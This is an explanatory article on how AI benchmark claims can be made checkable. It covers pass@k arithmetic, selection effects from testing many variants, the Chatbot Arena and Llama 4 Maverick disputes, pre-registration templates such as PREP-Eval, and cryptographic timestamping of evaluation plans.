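# Registered evaluation reports and reproducible test sets: making claims about AI performance checkable

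## What a performance claim asserts and what checking it involves

A performance claim is a statement that a named AI system reaches a given score on a given test under given conditions. Companies publish such claims with nearly every model they release, and people outside the company can rarely check them. Registered evaluation reports and reproducible test sets are two remedies. Before any results exist, the people running a registered evaluation deposit a dated plan that specifies the test, the settings and the pass mark. A reproducible test set is a fixed collection of questions with a fixed scoring rule, so somebody else can score the same model and compare the two scores.

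Suppose a company announces that Model M scores 85% on a 1,000-question test. Real claims are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that AI companies use coding scores to promote their models, and other firms use them to decide which tools to buy.

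The vendor is the company that develops Model M and controls access to it. A benchmark is a set of tasks together with a rule for scoring the answers; Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) compares benchmarks to standardized tests. Each task in the set is called an item. The harness is the software that sends items to the model, collects its answers and scores them.

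How a harness accesses the model depends on what the vendor has released. Many of the strongest models run only on computers that the vendor controls, and outsiders send text to them and receive text back through an API (application programming interface), a channel for requests from one program to another. With an open-weight model, the vendor publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone with enough hardware can download a copy and keep running it unchanged.

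### What "85%" leaves unsaid

The name "Model M" may cover more than one system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with two levels of safeguards. TechSpot reported that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version.

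Dates matter for a similar reason. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. One finding, from 2023, was that 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied were fake. The recent models they tested rarely invent references. The 2023 finding came from GPT-3.5, so the newer result doesn't show that the 55% figure was wrong. But a claim about "ChatGPT" with no version or date is hard to confirm or refute.

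A score also depends on which version of the test items was used. Editions of the same benchmark can differ greatly in difficulty. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists 90.8% for that model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) gives Google's figure for Gemini on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 19.1%. Repairs to faulty items also change scores. On a leaderboard from Princeton University, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 52.8% on the original airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service test, and 71.8% on a cleaned version. Vendors sometimes make the repairs themselves. In *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta discloses that it fixed the tests for five problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, three because even the official solution failed them and two because they needed internet access that Meta's machines lacked. Both reasons seem fair, but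 a reader who knew only the benchmark's name would not know that Meta had changed anything.

The number of attempts is easier to reason about, because the arithmetic is simple. Benchmark tables use "pass@k" for the share of items on which a model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. If the model has a chance *p* of getting an item right on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is

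1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For this to equal 85%, *p* must be 0.85 with one attempt, about 0.61 with two, and about 0.32 with five. So at the extreme, Model M could score 85% while getting only about a third of the questions right on any given try. In practice extra attempts help less than this, because items differ in difficulty and a model that fails an item once will often fail it again. Meta reports single attempts on most of its tests. It reports pass@2 on ARC-AGI-2 and pass@5 on ZeroBench to match the convention of the competition or leaderboard. On some coding tests it also averages over 15 attempts per problem, which makes the score less noisy but doesn't raise it.

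Prompts, tools and the harness can matter as much as any of this, especially on tests where the model works as an agent over many steps. Marie compared the tables that four vendors published in September 2026 and found Anthropic's Opus 5 listed at 75.4% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 in two of them and at 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. Meta's figure is lower on one test and much higher on the other, so vendors marking down their rivals wouldn't explain both gaps. Marie suspects differences in benchmark revision, harness, tools, budgets or scoring. The two 75.4% figures come from a single measurement, because Google copied its number from Anthropic's announcement.

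Simpler tests have the same problem. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports differences of up to 20 percentage points between nominally identical evaluations. It also describes how researchers at the company Hugging Face traced conflicting scores for one Llama model on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to the use of different harnesses.

A benchmark score depends partly on how the evaluator treats items that the model did not complete normally. When Fable 5's safeguards interrupted it on AutomationBench, Anthropic counted the item as a zero, according to the software company Vellum. The published result for Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model, as OpenAI noted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Suppose safeguards stop Model M on 40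 of its 1,000 items and it answers 816 of the other 960 correctly. Its score is 85% if the vendor drops the 40 items and 81.6% if the vendor counts them as failures.

And the sentence gives no hint of how many other results the vendor obtained and did not report.

### Three questions about a score

The phrase "verifiable claims" comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors that grew out of a workshop in April 2019. AI companies had by then published many statements of ethical principle, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies kept to them. The report noted that airline passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions around a manufacturer, rather than its publicity about safety. It defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely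 they are to be true. It recommended institutional mechanisms such as third-party audits, software mechanisms such as audit trails, and hardware mechanisms such as publicly funded computing power for academics to test industry's claims.

Brundage and colleagues concentrated on claims about safety, security, fairness and privacy. Applying their definition to test scores extends it somewhat, but it fits well. "Model M scores 85%" is barely falsifiable as it stands. If a critic runs the test and gets 78%, the vendor can answer that the critic used the wrong version, the wrong prompt or too few attempts, because the claim doesn't specify any of these. Specifying them opens the claim to refutation. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project to standardize evaluation records, covers much of the missing information: who ran the evaluation, on which model, with what settings, how they computed the metric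 and, where available, the model's answer to each item.

With the blanks filled in, a sceptic can still ask:

- Did the vendor produce the number in the way it describes?
- Did the vendor select the number after seeing the results?
- Does the test measure what the vendor says it measures?

A claim can have a good answer to one of these questions and a bad answer to another. A vendor might try twelve prompts, publish the best result and describe the winning prompt exactly. Anyone who repeats the procedure will get about 85%, but won't learn that the vendor tried eleven other prompts. Another vendor might choose one prompt in advance and run the test once, but report the wrong score because of a bug in its harness.

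Registration helps readers detect selection, because a dated plan shows what the evaluators had chosen before they knew the results. A pre-registration is a time-stamped plan that the evaluators deposit before the results exist. In a registered report, peer reviewers also examine the plan, and a journal accepts the study for publication, before the results exist. Fixed test sets and shared materials let other people repeat the work and check whether the vendor produced the number as described.

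Neither remedy shows whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, since a score can be perfectly reproducible even if the test measures something else. Researchers who study testing call an ability such as mathematical reasoning a construct, a quantity that can't be measured directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one way to look for construct validity by comparing benchmarks. If several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and their scores on these tests should correlate less with their scores on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity).

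For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the articles, 78.2%, defined the ability they meant to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Other researchers have criticized benchmarking too, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gathered about 100 publications from the previous eleven years that were mainly about its limitations.

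Bean and colleagues give an example of a problem that registration and replication would miss. Students sit AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle. Suppose Model M's 1,000 questions came from exams like this. The vendor could register the evaluation and publish everything, and ten other teams could also get 85%, but the claim "good at mathematics" would still mislead a customer who needs to process large numbers.

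### Re-scoring, re-running and re-testing

Checking whether the vendor produced the number as described can go to different depths, and each depth requires different things of the vendor.

Re-scoring means grading the saved answers again. For Model M, a checker would need the 1,000 answers, the answer key and the scoring code, but not access to the model. Re-scoring can catch arithmetic mistakes, items that the vendor dropped without saying so, and lenient grading. Grading often involves another AI model, so it is worth checking. Meta used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge answers on Humanity's Last Exam and gpt-oss-120b on several other tests, and a checker with the saved answers could use a different judge to see whether the score changes. Re-scoring cannot establish that the answers came from Model M or that the vendor obtained them under the stated settings.

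For that, someone has to re-run the evaluation by querying the same model again on the same items. The checker needs the items, the harness, the full settings and access to the same version of the model. Open weights keep that version available permanently, but an API does so only as long as the vendor keeps serving it. IBM Research reports that when the *Every Eval Ever* team re-ran models on tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard, most results matched the official ones, and the team traced the mismatches to defects in procedure. Vendors' own tests are often harder to repeat. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash is fairly informative by current standards, with a model identifier, default sampling settings and an average over five runs for the coding test SWE-Bench Pro. But Google ran that test on an internal version of its harness, so an outsider who got a different score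 could not tell whether the harness was the reason.

A successful re-run does not rule out contamination, which occurs when the test material, here the 1,000 questions and their answers, was in Model M's training data. A contaminated model may be recalling the answers, and it will recall them just as well the second time. Re-testing avoids this problem by using new questions of the same kind. The vendor still has to provide access to the model, but it can keep its original questions private as long as the checker knows how they were written or sampled.

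The new score will not be exactly 85%, so the checker needs to estimate how much the two scores could differ by chance. For a score of 85% on 1,000 independently drawn items, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so if only chance is involved, the scores will be within roughly 3 points of each other 95% of the time. A re-test score of 83% could therefore easily be due to chance, but a score of 79% would need an explanation.

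Models tested on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, scored significantly lower on a new set of similar questions. Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination, though they still judge the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics. Contamination isn't certain, because the new questions could also be harder. A checker who finds that Model M scores 79% on new questions has to rule that out, perhaps by giving both sets to people, or to older models whose training ended before the original set existed.

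## How choosing after seeing the results raises a score

A model may also do worse on new questions because of how the vendor picked the original score. Every test score includes some luck. A vendor that runs several versions of an evaluation and publishes the highest score will tend to publish a lucky one, and the luck won't carry over to new questions. This can happen without contamination, a bug or a false statement, and pre-registration exists mainly to prevent it.

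### The choices open to an evaluator

Methodologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for decisions about collecting, analysing and reporting data that researchers can still change after seeing some results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 of them under seven headings, from the choice of model to the contents of the final write-up. Vaccaro's subject is behavioural experiments, in which researchers put AI agents through economic games or moral dilemmas, but most of the list applies to performance tests too. The main choices in a performance test are these:

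| Choice | What an evaluator can do after seeing scores |
|---|---|
| Model variant | Test several fine-tuned versions and report the best |
| Prompt | Reword the instructions or swap the worked examples until the score rises |
| Temperature | Try several values of the setting that controls how random the answers are |
| Attempts | Retry failed items, or allow more tokens or tool calls |
| Answer parsing | Loosen the rule that finds the final answer in the model's text |
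| Subset | Drop faulty items, after checking mainly the ones the model got wrong |
| Metric | Report pass@5 rather than pass@1 |
| Comparison models | Leave out rivals that scored higher |
| Benchmarks | Leave out tests on which the model did badly |

A seemingly minor grading rule can change a model's score considerably. In April 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis began to accept answers like "The best answer is A" on multiple-choice questions. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this raised the overall score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout from 36 to 43, but raised Llama 4 Maverick's only from 49 to 50. The new rule seems reasonable, and Artificial Analysis doesn't sell either model, but a vendor that could choose the rule after seeing Scout's score under each one could have gained seven points.

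The last two rows of the table are especially hard for a reader to check. In *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for AI evaluations, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent system cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the developers had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had run others. If a developer reports twelve benchmarks, those could be all it ran or the best twelve of thirty.

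The choices also multiply, so three prompts, three temperatures, two parsing rules and two ways of treating refusals make 36 possible evaluations of one model on one benchmark. Vaccaro showed this with a test of anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates close to a number they have just seen. The test crossed nine models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 combinations. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores ranged from below zero to above 1 across the combinations. A researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring, and could even have found three models from different families that agreed. Some of the spread is probably real, since models may differ in how much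 they anchor. The experiment shows how much room researchers have to choose a result, but it didn't measure how often they abuse it.

Human studies also leave many choices open, but each new attempt is expensive because researchers have to recruit and pay participants and obtain ethics approval. Another run with a model takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try hundreds of combinations of choices and report only one. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Cheap reruns do help a sceptic who wants to try other prompts, but Vaccaro replies convincingly that rerunning the published code doesn't reveal the combinations the researcher discarded.

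Vaccaro thinks conventional benchmarks are less exposed than behavioural experiments, because fixed questions and standard metrics leave the evaluator fewer choices. That is plausible for a multiple-choice test with a standard harness, but less so for agent benchmarks such as AutomationBench, where the evaluator also chooses tools and budgets. Long agent tasks cost more to repeat, which offers some protection, though less against a vendor that runs its own model on its own computers.

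### The best of ten scores

Suppose a vendor has ten variants of a model, and each would get 80% right if it faced every question of the relevant kind. The vendor tests all ten on 500 questions. Each score has a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of the scores will fall between 78% and 82%, and the vendor publishes the highest of the ten.

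If the ten errors are independent and approximately normal, the largest averages 1.54 standard errors above zero. The standard error is 1.79 points, so the vendor will overstate the model's accuracy by about 2.75 points on average, reporting 82.75% when the true accuracy is 80%. The reported score will nearly always be too high. Each variant has about an even chance of scoring above 80%, so the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 1,000.

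The multiplier grows slowly with the number of variants. It is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty, so on this test, reporting the best of two variants raises the score by about one point, and reporting the best of fifty raises it by about four. Adding questions reduces this error, but also slowly. With 2,000 questions instead of 500, the score for the best of ten would still be about 1.4 points too high.

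Independent errors are an extreme assumption, because all ten variants answer the same 500 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, and picking the highest gains nothing from that. The vendor can profit only from luck that differs between variants. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two variants, the expected excess becomes

2.75 × √(1 − *ρ*).

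Variants of one model will usually succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. Suppose that for any two of them, one is right and the other wrong on 8% of the questions. Then *ρ* is 0.75 and the excess falls to about 1.4 points. If they differ on only 2%, it falls to about 0.7. The luck they share still affects the published score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

So for ten equally good variants on one test, 2.75 points is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. The errors are closer to independent when a vendor chooses among benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own questions. The calculation also leaves out choices such as the parsing rule, which change which answers count as correct and can raise a score more than luck does.

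It also assumes that no variant is better than the others. If some are, the winner is probably both better and luckier than average, and readers can't tell from the published score how much of its lead came from luck.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

This was the central issue in a dispute about a popular leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena and now Arena). Visitors to the site type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model *i* has a strength *π*ᵢ and beats model *j* with probability *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and a model with a 10-point lead about 51%.

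Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, assembled data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. In a sample from January to March 2025, they found 27 unreleased models that Meta was testing anonymously, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google was testing. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision tasks. They found none from academic labs. A vendor could see each variant's score and release only the best, and the site did not publish the other scores.

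In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a vendor that tested 20 variants and kept the best gained about 50 points. The paper's summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which looks like a figure left over from an earlier simulation. In March 2025 the researchers also ran an experiment on the real site, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

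LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two copies' confidence intervals, each about 20 points either way, overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a vendor that keeps the higher-scoring copy still raises its published score by selecting on that noise.

The operators made a better objection to the simulation in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. They said that the simulation drew ratings from a normal distribution, and that the spread the researchers chose determined the result. (The paper's current text describes simulated contests and a Bradley–Terry fit instead.) The operators ran their own simulation with identical models. After 50 tests and 3,000 votes, picking the best gained about 11 points, and the gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in. A direct calculation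 gives a similar answer. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 ratings should be roughly 14 points too high.

Luck alone therefore can't explain a 50-point gain from 20 variants at that number of votes. Most of the gain would have to come from variants that voters actually prefer. The operators see nothing wrong with this, because they think a benchmark should help vendors find their best model. That is reasonable, at least when the vendor releases the variant it picked and customers want what the voters want. But Singh and colleagues showed in another simulation that a vendor with many attempts can still outrank a vendor that submits only one model, even if the second vendor's models are better on average. Readers also can't see how good the first vendor's other attempts were, because those scores are unpublished.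 The programmer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first replies didn't address this.

The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues describe an undisclosed policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if the site had capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording had not made this clear.

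### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta released. The wording was easy to miss. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first reported that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction.

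LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder reported that this version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. The fall in rank somewhat exaggerates the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score.

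Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This means choosing a variant separately for each benchmark. If one variant is best at chat and another at coding, a table with the first one's chat score and the second one's coding score shows a combination that no single variant achieved.

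The leaderboard's rules are now stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, requires a vendor that wants a score listed before a model's general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest the model. If a vendor tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive afterwards. The vendor hadn't seen those votes when it chose the model, so they correct for luck as new questions would. LMArena's 2025 reply had proposed such a mark only for vendors that tested more than ten models in parallel.

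But vendors may still test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw a variant before its rating stabilizes. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time, but the 2026 rules require neither. A reader therefore can't tell whether a listed model was the vendor's only candidate or the best of 27.

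### Selection, fraud and elicitation

A vendor that invents a score, or credits one model with another's result, makes a false claim that someone with access to the right model can expose by re-running the test. Selection is harder to expose because every published number can be genuine. The Maverick case falls between the two because the score was real and Meta's announcement named the experimental version, but Meta used the score to promote a different model.

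Selection doesn't require bad intent either. Suppose an evaluator expects a score of about 80%, gets 74%, looks for a mistake and finds that the parser has been rejecting correct answers. Fixing the parser is right, and it raises the score to 79%. But if the first score had been 84%, the evaluator might not have looked, and would then have missed a parser that accepted wrong answers. Over many evaluations this habit pushes scores up, even though nobody ran ten versions and picked one. Gelman and Loken, whose work Vaccaro draws on, use the term "garden of forking paths" for the general problem that a researcher may carry out only one analysis but would have carried out a different one if the data had looked different.

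Elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out a model's best performance, can look from outside much like choosing after seeing the results. But anyone who wants to know what a model can do has to try elicitation. A clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak, which is a serious mistake when testing whether the model could help somebody do harm. Vaccaro accepts that a researcher may try fifteen prompts before settling on one, but wants the researcher to disclose all fifteen in the registration.

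An evaluator can avoid inflating a score through elicitation by tuning on one set of questions and scoring on another. Suppose the vendor tries its ten variants on 500 practice questions, keeps the best and runs it once on 500 new questions. If all ten have a true accuracy of 80%, the expected score on the new questions is 80%, not 82.75%. If one of them has a true accuracy of 84%, the vendor will probably pick it and can honestly report the improvement.

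Comparisons between models also require similar effort on each. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. OpenAI had changed the setup in ways that helped o1. Reiter calls this gaming, but allows that OpenAI could perhaps justify the changes. Even if it could, a customer who compares o1's score with a rival's learns little about which model is better if nobody has tuned the setup for the rival too.

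## What a pre-registration fixes and how to prove it came first

A vendor that wants credit for choosing its test in advance has to write the choices down precisely enough that it can't reinterpret them later, and give outsiders a reason to believe the date on the document. Researchers have proposed several templates for the plan, and decades ago cryptographers worked out good ways to prove the date, but a vendor can still cheat even when the date is valid.

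### PREP-Eval, from goals to final report

In PREP-Eval, Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators register their plan at the end of the third phase and complete the registration with a final report at the end of the sixth. The structure comes from CRISP-DM, a late-1990s guide to data-mining projects.

In phase 1, evaluators state the purpose of the evaluation and who will use the result. They identify the model by name and version, record whether it is fine-tuned, and restate the purpose as something measurable. For Model M, "find out whether it is good at mathematics" might become "estimate its accuracy on questions of this kind, with a margin of error under 2.5 percentage points". They also list their resources, risks and assumptions, and check whether the result they expect is influencing the design.

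In phase 2, evaluators review the available tests, choose one, justify the choice and decide how they will analyse the results. Carro and colleagues don't accept popularity as a sufficient reason for choosing a test. In phase 3, the evaluators write a project plan, circulate it for comment and submit it, with the decisions from the first two phases, to a repository that records the date. They can leave out sensitive details and can show the plan to the public or only to a trusted third party.

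Phase 4 is data collection. Evaluators prepare the test, run an optional small pilot, and then run the full test, recording the model version, settings, time and any error messages. In phase 5 they explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and estimate the uncertainty. In phase 6 they draw conclusions and upload the final report beside the plan. The report includes the prompts, the scoring rubrics and an explanation of each deviation from the registered plan.

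This leaves evaluators a lot of freedom after registration. The pilot comes after the plan, so they may change the prompt or the tools if the pilot goes badly. They may also revise the analysis and set exclusion rules after a first look at the data, as long as they document any changes. The documentation still helps, because if Model M's vendor registers a plan to count safeguard interruptions as wrong answers and then drops the 40 interrupted items, it has to disclose the change that raised its score from 81.6% to 85%.

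One worked example in the PREP-Eval paper shows, perhaps unintentionally, why the date of a plan matters. It applies the six phases to a study in which Casper and colleagues searched for prompts that make GPT-3, an old OpenAI model, write false statements. The plan's target is to raise the share of false completions from about 30% to more than 70%, and the study met it, with human raters judging 74% of the completions false. But Casper and colleagues had not registered a plan. Carro and colleagues reconstructed this one from the published paper, so a reader can't tell whether anyone had chosen the 70% target before seeing the result. The reconstructed plan also requires some diversity in the prompts but doesn't define a measure of it. The prompts turned out to be mostly about a few political topics, and nobody can say whether that was diverse enough.

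Carro and colleagues advise against using PREP-Eval for purely exploratory work, for evaluations with very short timelines and for routine evaluations with standard methods. The exception for routine evaluations seems too broad, because a vendor's release-day table of benchmark scores is routine, yet it is where the vendor has the most to gain from choosing which results to report. A one-page registration would suit such a table better than PREP-Eval's six phases.

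### What two other templates add

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives a shorter template for researchers who train models to predict outcomes, such as which passengers survived the Titanic. Before training any models, the researcher fills in part A, which states the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the metric and the baselines. The researcher then trains and adjusts models freely on one part of the data. Before using the test data, the researcher fills in part B, which records the final method and its settings, any changes to part A, and whether the researcher has already seen the test data. The researcher then uses the test data once.

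Part A is needed because the definition of success can change a result more than the model does. Hofman and colleagues describe a study of how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 reposts could be almost 100% accurate, largely because so few posts get that many, but a model that predicted the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first as a success and discard the second.

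Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents is the most exact about the model. The researcher gives a dated version instead of just "GPT-4" and copies the prompts word for word. The researcher also states the limits on tokens, time and retries, and the rule for handling refusals. If another model grades the answers, the researcher registers that model's version and prompt too. A researcher who plans to compare several models or prompts has to list them all in advance and report on each one. The researcher also discloses earlier trials and confirms that data collection has not begun.

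| | Carro and colleagues | Hofman and colleagues | Vaccaro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI evaluations of most kinds | Training and testing predictive models | Behavioural experiments on AI agents |
| When to register | Before data collection | Before training, and again before testing | Before data collection, in stages if necessary |
| Place for trial and error | Pilots after registration, with changes documented | Between the two registrations | Before registration, with the history disclosed |
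| Changes of plan | Explained in the final report | Listed in part B | Disclosed and justified |

A vendor making a performance claim should keep tuning separate from testing as Hofman and colleagues do, give the details Vaccaro asks for, and end with a list of deviations from the pre-registration.

### A specimen registration for Model M

Suppose the vendor wants to claim that Model M gets more than 85% of questions of a certain kind right. Its registration could look like this (all the details are invented):

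| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model M answers more than 85% of questions of this kind correctly. |
| Model | The snapshot "model-m-2026-11-02", a dated version that the vendor will not change. The harness stops if the API reports any other version. |
| Items | 1,000 test questions, drawn at random from a pool of 1,500. The other 500 are for development. The vendor registers a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file. |
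| Prompt and settings | The exact text in the attached file, without worked examples or tools. Temperature 0.7, and at most 8,000 tokens per answer. |
| Attempts | One per question. The harness resends a question, up to three times, only if the connection fails before an answer arrives. |
| Scoring | The attached script compares the last line of each answer with the key. |
| Exclusions | None. Refusals, safeguard interruptions and missing or unreadable answers count as wrong. |
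| Pass mark | 869 correct answers out of 1,000. |
| Analysis | The score with a 95% confidence interval. Any breakdown by topic is exploratory. |
| Earlier runs | The vendor tried 15 prompts on the development questions and kept the best. It has not run any version of Model M on the test questions. |
| If the model fails | Within 30 days, the vendor publishes the score, the answers and the statement "Model M did not reach the pass mark" on the page where it would have announced a pass. Another attempt needs a new registration that links to this one. |

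The pass mark is 869 instead of 850 to allow for luck. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would get 850 or more right about half the time, and even a model with a true accuracy of 84% would manage it about one time in five. With a pass mark of 869, the 85% model passes only about 5% of the time. The calculation is

0.85 + 1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) ≈ 0.869,

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that a normally distributed score exceeds 5% of the time. The higher mark has a cost, since a model with a true accuracy of 88% would miss it about 13% of the time.

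The plan allows no exclusions, but if some questions turn out to be faulty, the vendor can report a second score without them alongside the promised one, labeled as a deviation. The final entry sets a deadline for publishing the result, because a vendor that registers a test and publishes nothing may have failed the test or postponed it. Anyone who saw the registration can then ask for the result on day 31.

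### Trial and error before the freeze

The need for elicitation is probably the most serious objection to registering evaluations. An agent may fail because a tool times out, an instruction is ambiguous or the token budget runs out, and evaluators usually discover these problems by watching it fail. They can't do that if they have already frozen the setup.

A vendor can still tune its setup if it uses separate questions and registers before running the test. Model M's vendor works on the 500 development questions for as long as it likes, then freezes the setup, registers it and runs the 1,000 test questions once. Carro and colleagues suggest a similar division between tests that track a model's progress and tests of the finished model.

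Splitting tasks into a development set and a registered test set works less well for long agent tasks, which are expensive to write. If evaluators have 50 tasks and use half for development, the registered test has only 25. With a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points on 25 tasks, compared with 7 on all 50. Evaluators might do better to tune on a similar older benchmark, if one exists.

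The registered run may also hit a problem that never appeared in development. Vaccaro proposes registering a rule for each foreseeable problem. For example, researchers could commit to lengthening the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. If the problem was unforeseeable, the evaluators can fix it, run the test again and publish both scores, marking the second as a deviation. The second score is less trustworthy, because evaluators look harder for faults after a disappointing result.

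Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities can keep trying new prompts after the registered run. If 49 prompts fail and the fiftieth gets the model to complete a dangerous task from start to finish, the model has the ability, although picking the best prompt distorts an estimate of how often it succeeds. Registration is more useful when evaluators conclude that a model lacks an ability, because the plan shows how much effort they committed to before they knew the result.

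Using the test questions only once takes some discipline. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their template in 90-minute sessions to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to their choices before training a model. One student registered a method for filling gaps in the data, later thought of a better one and still kept to the plan. But when asked what they would do if the test score disappointed them, three of the six described adjusting the model and going back to the same test data. Six students from one university are too few to estimate how common this is, but their answers suggest that people need to understand why test data should be used only once, as well as fill in the template.

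### Proving the date

The simplest way to prove the date of a plan is to deposit it with a service such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which records when it arrived. Both services let authors keep a plan private until they are ready to publish it. A vendor might not want to show its plan even to the service, because the plan could reveal secret questions, an unreleased model or a pass mark that rivals would like to know. It can prove the date without showing the plan to anyone, as follows:

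1. The vendor generates a salt, which is a long random number, and keeps it secret. It joins the salt to the plan and computes the hash of the result. With SHA-256, a standard method, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the length of the plan, and changing a single comma gives a completely different hash.
2. The vendor sends the hash to an independent timestamping service. The service adds the date and time and signs them together with the hash, using a cryptographic key that only the service holds. It never sees the plan.
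3. The vendor enters the hash in a public log that is designed so that nobody can alter or remove an entry unnoticed.
4. The vendor runs the test.
5. The vendor publishes the plan and the salt with the results. Readers compute the hash for themselves and compare it with the one in the log. If the two match, the plan existed by the date of the timestamp.

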